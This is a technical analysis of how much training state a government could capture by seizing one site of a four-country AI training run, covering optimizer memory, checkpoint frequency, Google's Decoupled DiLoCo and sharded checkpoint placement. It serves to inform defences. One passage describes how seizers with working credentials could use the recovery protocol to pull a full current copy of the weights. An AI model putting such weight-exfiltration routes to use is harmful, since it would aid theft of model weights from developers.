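# What a state obtains by seizing one site of a multi-country AI training run: checkpoint copies, sharding and encryption

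## The training state, the sites and the ways a site can be seized

Developers train a large AI model by running one long computation on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). The computation produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. For most of the field's history, the whole computation ran in a single data centre, but that is changing. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres. The companies have not disclosed how far apart those data centres are. Kryś, Sharma and Egan expect the shortage of electric power at any one location to push more developers to do the same.

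When a run's data centres are in different countries, each government has physical power over part of the run. What it would get by using that power depends on engineering choices that developers usually make for other reasons, such as how often the run saves its progress and where the saved copies go. The example for comparing these choices is a hypothetical run that trains a model of 1 trillion parameters at four equal sites in countries A, B, C and D. A site is one data centre in the run, and the host state is the government of the country where the site is located.

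### Why the question has come up

*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) opens a nine-month project on which AI work can safely go to which countries. It cites the May 2025 agreements to build frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Physical danger is one concern (Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026), but jurisdiction bears most on seizure. A data centre abroad operates under local law, and the local government may have lawful-access powers to compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations. The paper adds that even close allies may have legal and intelligence rules that do not match American interests. It also lists theft of weights and covert access among the possible compromises, and warns that a host state could use an expensive facility as leverage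 in a diplomatic dispute. This is a scoping paper, and Brookings leaves it to later papers to map which governments hold which powers.

The company that runs a site often answers to a foreign government as well as the host state. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American companies operate 48 percent, weighted by investment value, of the 775 data-centre projects in its dataset, all of them outside the United States. At a site run by an American company, the host state controls physical access and the power supply, while the US government has legal authority over the operator, and the two may give conflicting orders.

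It is unclear how much American developers will keep building data centers abroad. On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that do so, but gave no rate or date (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Six days later, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (The National, 2026) still described Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi whose partners include OpenAI, as going ahead.

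### What a run keeps besides the weights

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the GPUs pass a batch of data through the model, measure the error of its predictions, and compute a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and rate at which a change in that parameter would change the error. A procedure called the optimizer then turns the gradients into small changes to the weights. Most developers of language models use Adam or a close relative of it. Adam does not rely on the latest gradient alone. For each parameter it keeps two running averages, *m* for the gradient and *v* for the gradient's square, and uses both to update the weight *w*:

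m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here *g* is the new gradient, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and its size depends on the step count. Typical values are 0.9 for β₁ and between 0.95 and 0.999 for β₂, so *m* reflects roughly the last ten gradients and *v* the last twenty to one thousand. Dividing by √v gives each parameter its own step size.

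Large runs also commonly store the weights twice, a practice called mixed precision. GPUs calculate faster with short numbers, so most of the arithmetic uses working weights of 2 bytes each. But 2-byte numbers are too coarse to accumulate small changes. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, rounding erases any update smaller than about 0.2 percent of the weight. The optimizer therefore applies its updates to a second copy, called the master weights, which uses 4 bytes per weight. It then rounds the result back into the working copy.

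Together these numbers make up nearly all of the training state, meaning everything the run needs in order to continue exactly where it was.

| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | Size for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
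| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The accounting goes back to *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), which gives 16 bytes per parameter, or about 16 TB for a trillion parameters, because it also counts 2 bytes for the gradient. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this convention. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state from one moment, can leave out the gradients because the run saves it after the optimizer has used them. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts a large model's checkpoint at roughly 14 bytes per parameter. The remaining items take up almost no space: the step counter, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the training data, which keeps a resumed run from repeating or skipping material.

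A checkpoint can take less than 14 bytes per parameter. Rounding the master weights recreates the working weights, so a checkpoint can omit the working weights and take only 12 bytes per parameter. *M+Adam* (2026) lists recipes that use lower-precision numbers and keep only 6 to 8 bytes per parameter for the master weights and running averages together. With those recipes, a trillion-parameter run would have 6 to 8 TB to save instead of 14 TB. The model itself would still take 2 TB at 2 bytes per weight.

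Those 2 TB are all that someone needs to use the model. Answering a prompt involves no gradients or updates, so it doesn't require the running averages. Developers themselves save weights for use separately from checkpoints for resuming training. For example, the run in *FlashNext-RL* (2026), which trains a Qwen model by reinforcement learning, saves one 923 GB checkpoint for resuming and about 225 GB of 16-bit weights for serving and evaluation.

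Continuing the run is harder with the weights alone. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats the optimizer values as essential to a successful restart, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that omitting them can lead to large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. The formulas above suggest that this happens because Adam, with *m* and *v* back at zero, has to estimate a step size for each of a trillion parameters from a handful of gradients. They also suggest that the damage is temporary, because the averages cover at most a thousand steps or so and would build up again as training continued. A state that obtained only the weights could probably restart with a low learning rate, wait out the disturbance and train the model further if it had the hardware and the data, but it could not reproduce the path that the original run would have taken.

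### Two ways to divide a model among four countries

In the replicated layout, which engineers call data parallelism, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their updates to the model. In the split layout, each site holds and trains only part of the model, such as a quarter of its layers, and sends its intermediate results to the next site. Layers are the successive stages of calculation through which every input passes, and engineers call dividing a model by layers pipeline parallelism.

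| Country | Holds in the replicated layout | Holds in the split layout |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whole model: 2 TB of working weights, 14 TB of training state | First quarter of the layers: 0.5 TB of working weights, 3.5 TB of training state |
| B | Whole model, same sizes | Second quarter of the layers, same sizes as A |
| C | Whole model, same sizes | Third quarter of the layers, same sizes as A |
| D | Whole model, same sizes | Last quarter of the layers, same sizes as A |

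A site must hold these amounts to do its share of the training, but what it saves to disk is a separate decision. A site that trains a quarter of the layers may store checkpoints of the entire model, while one that trains the entire model may store none.

Real runs mix the methods. Developers first cut the model into slices that fit on groups of GPUs and then replicate each slice, as Wang and colleagues describe. For a seizure, only the division between countries matters, because whoever takes the site in A takes all of its GPUs. Countries could also be linked by an intermediate arrangement, such as the one Rajbhandari and colleagues devised, in which every copy keeps all the working weights but only its own fraction of the optimizer's numbers, including the master weights. Across the four sites, this would leave each country with 2 TB of working weights and a quarter of the other 12 TB,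 or 5 TB in all. Each country would then hold a complete, usable model but only part of the training state.

Over long distances the replicated layout is the better-tested choice. Kryś and colleagues report methods that let replicated copies synchronise far less intensively, often by a factor of up to 500. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the ordinary internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Between exchanges the copies drift apart a little, since each contains only its own site's latest learning. Kryś and colleagues say it is still an open question whether similar savings are possible when the model itself is split. The replicated layout therefore suits distant sites best, but it also puts a whole model within reach of every host state.

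### Where the state lies within a site

A site can hold training state in storage, host memory and GPU memory. Storage means solid-state drives, either inside the training servers or in a separate system on the network, and it keeps its contents without power. Host memory is the working memory attached to a server's central processor. GPU memory is on the GPU and is much faster than host memory. Both kinds of memory lose their contents when the power goes off.

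Modern GPUs have enough memory that a small part of a data centre can hold the state of even a very big model. The GPUs in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) have about 298 GB each and work in tightly linked groups of 72. By capacity alone, 47 of them could hold the example's 14 TB state. A real run spreads the state over many more because their memory must also hold the intermediate results of the calculation.

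Some systems move part of the state out of the GPUs. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) keeps the master weights and both running averages in host memory and leaves the 2-byte weights on the GPU. In the example, that would put 12 TB in host memory and 2 TB on the GPUs. In the system of Wang and colleagues, checkpoint data also passes through host memory on its way from the GPU to the drive. They describe earlier systems that take a snapshot in memory and then write it to storage while training continues. In such systems, the newest complete copy at times exists only in memory.

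Checkpoints can be stored close to the GPUs or far from them. The run in *FlashNext-RL* writes its full checkpoint to the training server's own drive, where a save takes about 70 seconds. The developers accept that the copy is lost if someone replaces that server. A developer could also send checkpoints to another building or another country, but saves would be slower.

### Three kinds of seizure

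In a power-off seizure, the site loses power before or during the entry. The operator may have shut it off after a warning, or the host state may have cut it, deliberately or by accident. Anything the run held in memory at the site is lost, so the host state gets only the drives and the powered-down machines.

In a live seizure, the host state takes the machines while they are running and keeps them running. It gets the drives, as before. It also gets the live state, which is the training state in GPU and host memory at that moment, if its technicians can find a way to read it. This kind of seizure is hard to hide, because operators at the other three sites would notice within one synchronisation that the fourth had stopped responding or had begun to behave oddly. They could then shut it out of the run.

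The host state can compel cooperation without entering the site, by ordering the operator to hand over copies or let officials use its systems, perhaps under a duty of secrecy. This is the case closest to the lawful-access powers that worry Brookings, and it is the most favourable for the host state in two respects. Unlike soldiers, the operator's staff know the software and have working credentials. The order can also stay in force for months, so the host state receives each new checkpoint as the run produces it. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, observes that when foreign states steal weights over networks, the weights cannot be recalled and the system they came from goes on working normally. A copy the operator makes under orders does not disturb the run either, and the developer abroad may never learn of it.

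Governments do use legal powers against foreign-owned technology companies on their soil. Turner (2026), in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, reports that the Chinese owner of a Dutch semiconductor manufacturer is now seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands in treaty arbitration, after the Dutch government intervened on grounds of national security. The dispute concerns a chip maker, not a training run, but it illustrates that a claim for compensation, even a very large one, comes after the intervention and does not undo it.

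### What counts as capture

A host state that seizes a site gets the chips and buildings whatever the storage policy. The policy affects how much of the training state it captures, whether it can read that data, and how old the data is.

With a complete set of weights, the host state can run the model. With the complete training state, it can also continue the run as if it had never been interrupted. The 3.5 TB that country A holds in the split layout allow neither, because they contain the full training state for only a quarter of the layers, and every prompt has to pass through all of them. A complete 2 TB set of weights can therefore be worth far more to the host state than this larger but partial holding.

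A capture is readable if the host state can turn the bytes back into weights. Encryption is the main obstacle. File format used to be a lesser one, because a checkpoint could be tied to the exact arrangement of GPUs that wrote it, but developers have been removing that dependence for their own convenience. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software for models of up to 1.2 trillion parameters. The software labels every saved chunk with its place in the whole model, so that a run can resume on a different arrangement of machines. The same feature would help a host state load a checkpoint on the hardware of one site instead of four.

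A captured copy's age is the number of training steps between when it was saved and the seizure. If a run saves every *n* steps and the seizure comes at a random time, the latest checkpoint is on average *n*/2 steps old. Wang and colleagues use this figure to estimate the work lost in a crash, *n*/2 × *m* × *t* for *m* GPUs and *t* seconds per step. The same product measures the work a captor would have to redo to catch up. If the example run saves every 100 steps and each step takes 20 seconds, the newest checkpoint is about 17 minutes old on average and never much more than half an hour old, not counting the time it takes to save. In a 90-day run, 17 minutes is about 0.013% of the training. Age starts to matter when a site receives copies only occasionally, such as once a month.

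## Why fault tolerance leads to full copies at every site

Developers save checkpoints because machines break, and the usual reasoning about breakdowns seems to lead straight to a full copy of the training state in every country. An engineer planning the four-site run could put it like this:

1. Large runs fail often.
2. A run recovers quickly only if a recent copy of its state is close to the machines that need it.
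3. A run can lose a whole site, so a copy must also exist somewhere else.
4. Therefore every site should store a full, recent copy.

The premises mostly hold up. The conclusion asks for more than they support, and the excess is what a host state would capture.

### How often a large run fails

If every chip fails independently at the same average rate, the average time between failures anywhere in the run is one chip's average time between failures divided by the number of chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a rate of one failure per chip per year. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so a run on 150,000 chips would average one failure every 3.5 minutes, and a run on 1.2 million chips one every 26 seconds.

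They call this rate aggressive and chose it to stress their system. Real runs have failed less often. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026), a comparison of recovery methods, cites Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose training was interrupted more than 400 times in 54 days, or about once every 3.2 hours. Meta used roughly 16,000 GPUs, so each GPU accounted for an interruption about once in six years. At that lower rate, a run on 150,000 chips would still be interrupted about every 21 minutes, which is often enough for the argument to hold.

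A single broken chip matters so much because ordinary data-parallel training runs in lockstep. Every GPU contributes to each exchange of gradients, and if one is missing, the rest cannot continue. Aljbab and Barrak killed one of eight workers in each of eight training set-ups, and six of the set-ups halted completely. The surviving workers in those six took about ten minutes to detect the loss, because PyTorch, the training software, has a default timeout of 600 seconds.

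### How often to save, and how near to keep the copy

After a failure, the run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Frequent saves reduce the repeated work, but training usually pauses for each of them. J. W. Young worked out the best compromise in 1974, and J. T. Daly refined it in 2006. Let τ be the training time between saves, δ the pause for each save, and *M* the average time between failures. The pauses take up a share δ/τ of the run. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and wastes τ/2, once in every *M*. The total share of time lost is therefore

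δ/τ + τ/(2M)

As τ grows, the pauses cost less and the repeated work costs more. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −δ/τ² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives

τ = √(2δM)

At this interval the run loses a share √(2δ/M) of its time.

| Time between failures | Best interval if a save takes 1 second | Best interval if a save takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 hours | 2.5 minutes (1.3% of time lost) | 8 minutes (4% lost) |
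| 3.5 minutes | 20 seconds (10% lost) | 65 seconds (31% lost) |

The example run saves every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. By Young's formula, that would be the best interval if the run failed every 3.2 hours and each save stopped training for nearly three minutes. Newer systems pause training for much less time. *CheckFreq* (Mohan, Phanishayee and Chidambaram, 2021) uses the snapshot method described earlier, in which training continues during the write to disk, and in its tests saving slowed training by at most 3.5 percent. The formula gives a shorter interval when pauses are shorter, so a developer who improves checkpointing in this way should save more often, which leaves a more recent copy for whoever seizes the drives.

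The formula leaves out the time it takes to reload the copy. That time doesn't change the best interval, but it adds to the delay after every failure, and over long distances it depends mainly on the link's speed. The example's 14 TB is 112 trillion bits, which takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes, to send over a 100 Gbit/s link, even if nothing else is using the link. The two slower speeds below are the ends of the range that *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google DeepMind blog post, reports for a real run between US regions.

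| Link speed | Whole training state (14 TB) | One quarter (3.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Gbit/s | 15.6 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 5 Gbit/s | 6.2 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |

If all four sites waited 19 minutes at each failure, a run that failed every 3.2 hours would spend almost a tenth of its time waiting. A run that failed every 3.5 minutes would hardly ever finish loading before the next failure. There is a strong case for keeping a copy nearby, because many machines within a site can read their own slices at the same time. If 1,000 servers hold 14 GB each, on drives that read 5 GB per second, loading takes about three seconds.

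### Losing a whole site

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities on 1 March 2026. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and took direct hits, and the third was in Bahrain. Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building by dividing each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that should not fail together. The attack took two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). It advised customers to move their work to other regions, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026).

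A run that cannot reach its checkpoint for weeks is hardly better off than one that has lost it, even if the outage left the drives intact. An attacker doesn't need to destroy the building to cause such an outage, since disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, according to Brookings. These strikes hit two countries on the same day, so a developer can't safely assume that a run will lose only one site at a time. The developer also loses a site when a state seizes it, and a copy abroad lets the run continue.

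Chips in a large run may fail every few minutes, but a whole site may fail only once every few years, so the copy kept abroad can be somewhat older than the one kept in the same building. If a site sends its state abroad over a 5 Gbit/s link and each transfer takes a little over six hours, the newest complete copy abroad is between six and twelve hours old. Losing the site would then set the run back by at most about half a day, or 0.6 percent of a 90-day run.

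### Where the conclusion overreaches

To recover quickly from a crash, a site needs a nearby copy of the part of the model it trains. In the split layout, the site in country A needs only its own 3.5 TB, and storing the other 10.5 TB there would not speed up its recovery. In the replicated layout, each site trains the whole model, so the need for fast recovery does lead to a full copy at every site, but only because the layout already puts the whole model there.

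The intermediate arrangement described earlier, with all the working weights at each site but only a quarter of everything else, would reduce the nearby copy to 5 TB. It is hard to run over long distances because, after every step, each site would have to fetch the three quarters of the working weights that the other sites had just updated. That is 1.5 TB in a 20-second step, or 600 Gbit/s.

For a run to survive the loss of a site, the remaining sites must together hold the whole training state, but none of them needs to hold all of it. If a run has *n* equal sites and must survive the loss of any *f* of them, any *n* − *f* sites must jointly hold 14 TB, so each must hold at least 14/(*n* − *f*) TB. With four sites, the minimum per site is 4.7 TB to survive one loss, 7 TB for two and 14 TB for three. The developer must store full copies in all four countries only if the run has to survive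 the loss of any three sites at once. To survive a single loss, the developer could keep each quarter of the state at two sites.

Full copies are simpler than pieces spread across sites. A site can restart from any one other site, without collecting pieces from several countries over links that may be down in the same crisis. Full copies are also cheap to store, since 14 TB fits on a single large drive. In the replicated layout, the surviving sites have the state anyway, so a full backup abroad needs no extra traffic. A developer therefore has little reason to store less than a full copy at each site unless it is worried about theft or seizure.

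### How Google's Decoupled DiLoCo works

In April 2026 Google published a training system, Decoupled DiLoCo, that follows the full-copy approach closely. DiLoCo stands for "distributed low-communication". In the original version, several groups of chips, called learners, each train their own full copy of the model for *H* steps and then compare how far their weights have moved. If θₘ(t) stands for the weights of learner *m* at step *t*, its movement is

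Δₘ = θₘ(t − H) − θₘ(t)

A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, averages these movements and applies the result to the shared model. Exchanging weights only every *H* steps greatly reduces the traffic, but every learner still had to wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes the wait. With one learner in each of the four countries, training would go as follows:

1. Each learner takes ordinary training steps on its own data. After every step, the software copies the new weights from the chips into the host memory next to them, so that they can go out over the network while the chips carry on.
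2. A central synchronizer, or syncer, holds the shared version of the model and the outer optimizer's values. It runs on ordinary processors and has one part for each learner.
3. The system divides the weights into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so every fragment has its turn once in 24 steps.
4. The syncer goes ahead once a minimum number of learners have reported, which in most of Google's experiments was a single learner. It allows the others a short grace period, merges what has arrived with more weight for learners that have processed more data, and sends the new fragment to all of them. Each learner then overwrites its own version of that fragment.

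If the site in country B drops out, the syncer gives it a weight of zero and the other three sites continue training. The traffic is modest. In the example, one fragment of the model weights, at 2 bytes each, is about 83 GB. Sending it across a border within a 20-second step would take 33 Gbit/s.

The learners run at different speeds, so if each saved its state on its own schedule, the files might be inconsistent. For example, a learner's file could include an update that the syncer's file lists as not yet sent. Douillard, Rush and colleagues solve this with a snapshot method that Chandy and Lamport published in 1985. At a set step count, the syncer saves its own state and includes that count as a marker in its next message to each learner. When a learner receives the marker, it saves its weights and optimizer values to its own directory and confirms the save in its next message back. The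 syncer also records any messages that were still on their way to it when it began the snapshot. It leaves out failed learners, and the snapshot is complete once all the others have confirmed.

A learner that has lost its memory normally recovers by copying a healthy learner rather than by going back to disk. It reconnects to the syncer, waits for the first fragment, and requests a copy that matches that fragment's step count. The healthy learner sends its weights and optimizer values once it has reached that count. Meanwhile the recovering learner stores incoming fragments, and at the end it applies them to the copy. Douillard, Rush and colleagues limit the whole procedure to 24 steps so that the copy does not become too stale.

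That limit is hard to meet for a trillion-parameter model. In the example, 24 steps last eight minutes, and moving 14 TB in that time takes about 230 Gbit/s. Over a 100 Gbit/s link, the transfer would take 56 steps and would start to delay the other learners after the 24th.

A host state could also use the recovery procedure to obtain a copy. Suppose officials cut the power when they enter the site in country A, erasing everything in memory. If they restart the machines with working credentials and the other sites still accept the connection, a learner abroad would send them a complete and current copy, including the optimizer values. The syncer has no special logic for recovery and broadcasts its latest fragment to every connected learner. The developer would need a separate way to block the site and would have to use it quickly.

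### Simulated failures and a real run

Douillard, Rush and colleagues measure goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training steps. The figures below come from simulations with one failure per chip per year. "Elastic" means a lockstep run can drop the failed chips and continue with the rest.

| Set-up | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One lockstep run, not elastic | 72% | 27% |
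| One lockstep run, elastic | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 learners | 96% | 82% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% |

Douillard's blog post compares the 88 percent at 1.2 million chips with 27 percent. The paper's main comparison is with the 58 percent for an elastic run, which is fairer because an elastic run is the stronger baseline.

In the simulation, eight learners on 1.2 million chips do exactly as well as one elastic run on 150,000. The gain comes from confining each failure to an eighth of the chips, so eight learners on one campus would show the same improvement. The results are good evidence for dividing a run into independent groups, each with its own copy of the model, but not for placing those copies under several governments.

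To check whether the looser coordination harmed the model, the team trained a real 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and imposed failures to match those of 1.2 million simulated chips. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on vision benchmarks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for an elastic lockstep run under the same conditions.

In a smaller experiment over real distances, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one data centre, while ordinary data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten to twenty times slower. They call the comparison with data-parallel training somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large run would arrange for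 more bandwidth.

The run shows that replicated training works over slow links, but it is weaker evidence about recovery at the size of the example. At 14 bytes per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model has a training state of 168 GB, which takes four and a half minutes to send over a 5 Gbit/s link. The example's 14 TB would take more than six hours over the same link.

### Copying compared with other ways to recover

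A recovery method can write the state to disk, copy it into another machine's memory, or do nothing until a warning arrives. Aljbab and Barrak tested these options on the same eight GPUs. The results below are for a lockstep set-up in which every GPU holds a full copy of a small image model whose state is 205 MB.

| Method | Slowdown in normal running | Time to restore | Steps repeated after a failure |
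|---|---|---|---|
| Write to disk every 100 steps | 0.5% | 0.16 s | about 50 |
| Copy to another machine's memory every 100 steps | 3.8% | 0.02 s | about 50 |
| Copy to another machine's memory every step | 372% | 0.02 s | at most 1 |
| Save only when a warning arrives | none by design | 0.9 s, including the save | almost none |

A copy in memory restores the state 0.14 seconds sooner than a copy on disk, but it slows training by a further 3.3 percentage points. Aljbab and Barrak calculate that the faster recovery makes up for this slowdown only if failures occur roughly every four seconds. They also estimate that the machines need 2 to 10 seconds to reconnect after a failure with either method, which is far longer than the 0.14 seconds saved. With larger states of about 2.5 to 2.7 GB per GPU, copying into memory slowed training by 14 to 176 percent, depending on how the set-up divided the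 model.

These were old GPUs, and the states were thousands of times smaller than 14 TB. Aljbab and Barrak also calculated most of the restore times from bandwidth, as lower bounds. The percentages will not carry over to a trillion-parameter run, and Aljbab and Barrak do not claim that they will. One structural result is more likely to carry over. When they killed two workers at once in a lockstep set-up that kept two spare copies of the state in other machines' memory, training halted because the software could not regroup around the missing workers. Only a set-up in which workers exchange weights with their neighbours, without any global step, recovered consistently. A full copy at every site therefore does not guarantee that a run survives losing a site. The training software must also be able to continue without the missing site, as Decoupled DiLoCo can.

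Saving only on a warning is attractive when seizure is the worry, because the site makes no regular copies. But the warning must come early enough for the save to finish. In the tests, which used small checkpoints, saving took about a second. Sending 14 TB to another country at 100 Gbit/s takes 19 minutes, and a host state planning a seizure would try to give less notice than that.

### What the host state finds on disk

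Suppose the example run uses Decoupled DiLoCo, and each learner's directory is stored unencrypted on drives at its own site. A government that seizes the site in country A gets that learner's weights and optimizer values, the full 14 TB. The seized files may lack part of the syncer's state, since each of the four sites might store only a quarter of the outer optimizer's values. Without the missing part, the government could not continue the four-country run exactly, but it could still use the model and go on training it at a single site. Seizing a second site would give it more chips but almost no new information about the model.

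The age of the files depends on the interval between snapshots, which Google's design lets the developer choose. Mohan and colleagues limit that age with a system that finishes writing each checkpoint before it starts the next, so a power cut during a write leaves the previous checkpoint intact. After an interruption, the newest complete checkpoint is at most two intervals old, and one interval old on average. With the example's 100-step interval, that is at most 67 minutes and on average 33, which is still only 0.03 percent of a 90-day run. The earlier average of 17 minutes was lower because it did not count the time spent writing.

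Careless checkpointing can leave the captor without a usable checkpoint. In 2021, Mohan and colleagues found that some official PyTorch example scripts overwrote the previous checkpoint file with each new one, so a crash during a save could make the only copy unusable. A careful developer avoids this, so a power-off seizure almost always yields at least one intact checkpoint.

Decoupled DiLoCo also lets the developer do without most of these files. Learners recover from each other, so the disk checkpoint is mainly a fallback for failures too severe for that. If the developer saved to disk once a day, the copy a captor found would be at most about a day, or 1 percent of the run, out of date. The developer could also keep disk checkpoints only at the site in the country it trusts most, because the snapshot procedure already lets missing learners fetch their state from another learner when the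 run resumes. The sites in the other three countries would then hold the training state only in memory, and a power-off seizure there would yield no checkpoint from the drives. But if one of those sites lost power for ordinary reasons, it would have to reload 14 TB from abroad, which can take hours on a slow link.

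## Sharded checkpoints and where the shards are stored

A developer that wants neither a full copy in every country nor a single store far from most of the machines can divide the checkpoint among the sites. Software for training large models already divides checkpoints among machines, because thousands of machines writing at once finish much sooner than one would. This division gives no protection against a seizure unless the pieces are stored in different countries.

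### How a sharded checkpoint works

No GPU in a large run holds the whole training state, and collecting it in one place for every save would be slow. Each process, which normally runs one GPU, therefore writes only its own part. Engineers call this part a shard, meaning a readable slice of the training state. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), whose documentation dates in its current form from July 2026, works this way and produces at least one file per process. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, describe a similar system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs on tens of thousands of GPUs. A save in ByteCheckpoint goes as follows:

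1. Each process lists the pieces it holds of each tensor. A tensor is a block of numbers, such as the weight matrix of one layer.
2. A coordinating process collects the lists, decides who writes what when several processes hold the same numbers, and sends back a plan. Planning took 62 seconds for a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs, so the software does it once and reuses the result.
3. Each process copies its pieces from GPU memory to host memory, and training continues.
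4. In the background, each process writes three files to storage: one for weights, one for optimizer values and one for small items such as the state of the random-number generator. Some processes also save the position in the training data.
5. The software writes one index file for the whole checkpoint. For every piece, the index gives the tensor's name, the piece's position in the tensor, and the file and byte range that contain it.

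With 8,960 GPUs, that makes more than 26,000 files per checkpoint. Even a small run produces many files. In *DataStates-LLM*, a 13-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs has 204 per checkpoint. The shard boundaries depend on how the calculation is divided among GPUs, not on any decision about storage.

The index is what lets a run resume on a different number of machines. Suppose four GPUs hold a matrix of 12,000 rows, with 40,000 bytes per row. The index would contain entries like these:

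| File | Rows of the matrix | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | 1 to 3,000 | 120 MB |
| GPU 2 | 3,001 to 6,000 | 120 MB |
| GPU 3 | 6,001 to 9,000 | 120 MB |
| GPU 4 | 9,001 to 12,000 | 120 MB |

If the run resumes on three GPUs, each needs 4,000 rows, and the middle one needs rows 4,001 to 8,000. Its process looks up the matrix in the index, skips the first 40 MB of GPU 2's file and reads the other 80 MB. Then it reads the first 80 MB of GPU 3's file. Engineers call this resharding, and it is routine. Wan and colleagues found that jobs on ByteDance's platform needed it nearly 35,000 times in six months.

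A host state that seized a full set of shards would normally find the index with them, because PyTorch puts it in the same folder. Keeping the index abroad would give the developer only weak protection, because the shards are plain numbers and an engineer who knew the model's architecture could probably work out from their sizes and order where most of them belong.

### Sharding by machine and sharding by site

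Suppose the example run writes its 14 TB training state as 10,000 shards of 1.4 GB each. If all 10,000 are on drives in country A, the government of A can seize a full copy and load it using only the index and ordinary software. The same would be true if the training state were split into a million shards. How much of the training state the government can seize depends on which shards are at the site, and three placements show how much the amount can vary.

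| Placement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded within each site, with a copy at every site | 14 TB | 14 TB | 14 TB | 14 TB |
| Sharded across the four sites, one copy in all | 3.5 TB | 3.5 TB | 3.5 TB | 3.5 TB |
| All shards in one central store in D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 TB |

The top row is the Decoupled DiLoCo example from the previous section, in which every host state can seize a full copy.

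In the split layout, the checkpoint is sharded across the sites automatically if each site saves the layers it trains to its own drives. In the replicated layout, GPUs at all four sites hold the same numbers, so the software has to select which of them will write. PyTorch has a mode in which several groups of GPUs each hold a whole model, divided among the group's members. According to its documentation, only one group should save. If each group were a site, one country would get the whole checkpoint and the other three would get nothing. Wan and colleagues found that this approach overloads the group that saves. To speed up saving, their software gives each piece to whichever process has the least to write so far. With local drives at each site, the example run would then leave about 3.5 TB in each country, and no government could seize a complete checkpoint from the drives at one site.

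Pieces of a checkpoint from different replicas can be combined only if the replicas are identical, as they are in lockstep training. Under Decoupled DiLoCo, the learners' states diverge between exchanges, so pieces from different learners would not form the state of any one of them.

Within one region, large developers' usual practice is closest to a central store. On ByteDance's platform, local disks are for debugging, and serious runs save their checkpoints to network storage. This is mainly a version of the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which spreads files over many servers and can hold hundreds of petabytes in ByteDance's installation. If such a store were in country D, the host states of A, B and C would find no finished checkpoints on their drives, and D would have all of them. In the replicated layout, the site in D could write its own copy of the model, so no checkpoint would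 have to cross a border. In the split layout, A, B and C would each have to send 3.5 TB per checkpoint, which takes about an hour and a half over a 5 Gbit/s link.

Storing shards in different countries does little by itself against a host state that compels the operator to cooperate. When staff in country A tell the software to load a checkpoint, it reads the index and fetches the shards from wherever they are. If A's machines are allowed to read the shards in B, C and D, the staff can assemble all 14 TB from their own site. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit each site to its own shards and lift the limit only for a recovery it had confirmed through another channel. ByteDance's storage already has a layer that authenticates requests and limits their rate, and that layer could enforce such a rule.

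### How much the spare copies add

With one copy of each shard, losing any site destroys a quarter of the checkpoint. The run needs spare copies, and these raise the share at each site. Let the whole training state have size *T*, and let shard *i* have size *sᵢ* and lie at *rᵢ* of the *S* sites. Together the sites hold

r₁·s₁ + r₂·s₂ + r₃·s₃ + …

If the run must survive the loss of any one site, every shard must be stored at two or more sites, so every *rᵢ* is at least 2 and the sum is at least 2*T*. The average site therefore holds at least 2*T*/*S*, or a share of 2/*S*. If the run must survive the loss of any two sites, every shard must be stored at three or more, and the average share is at least 3/*S*.

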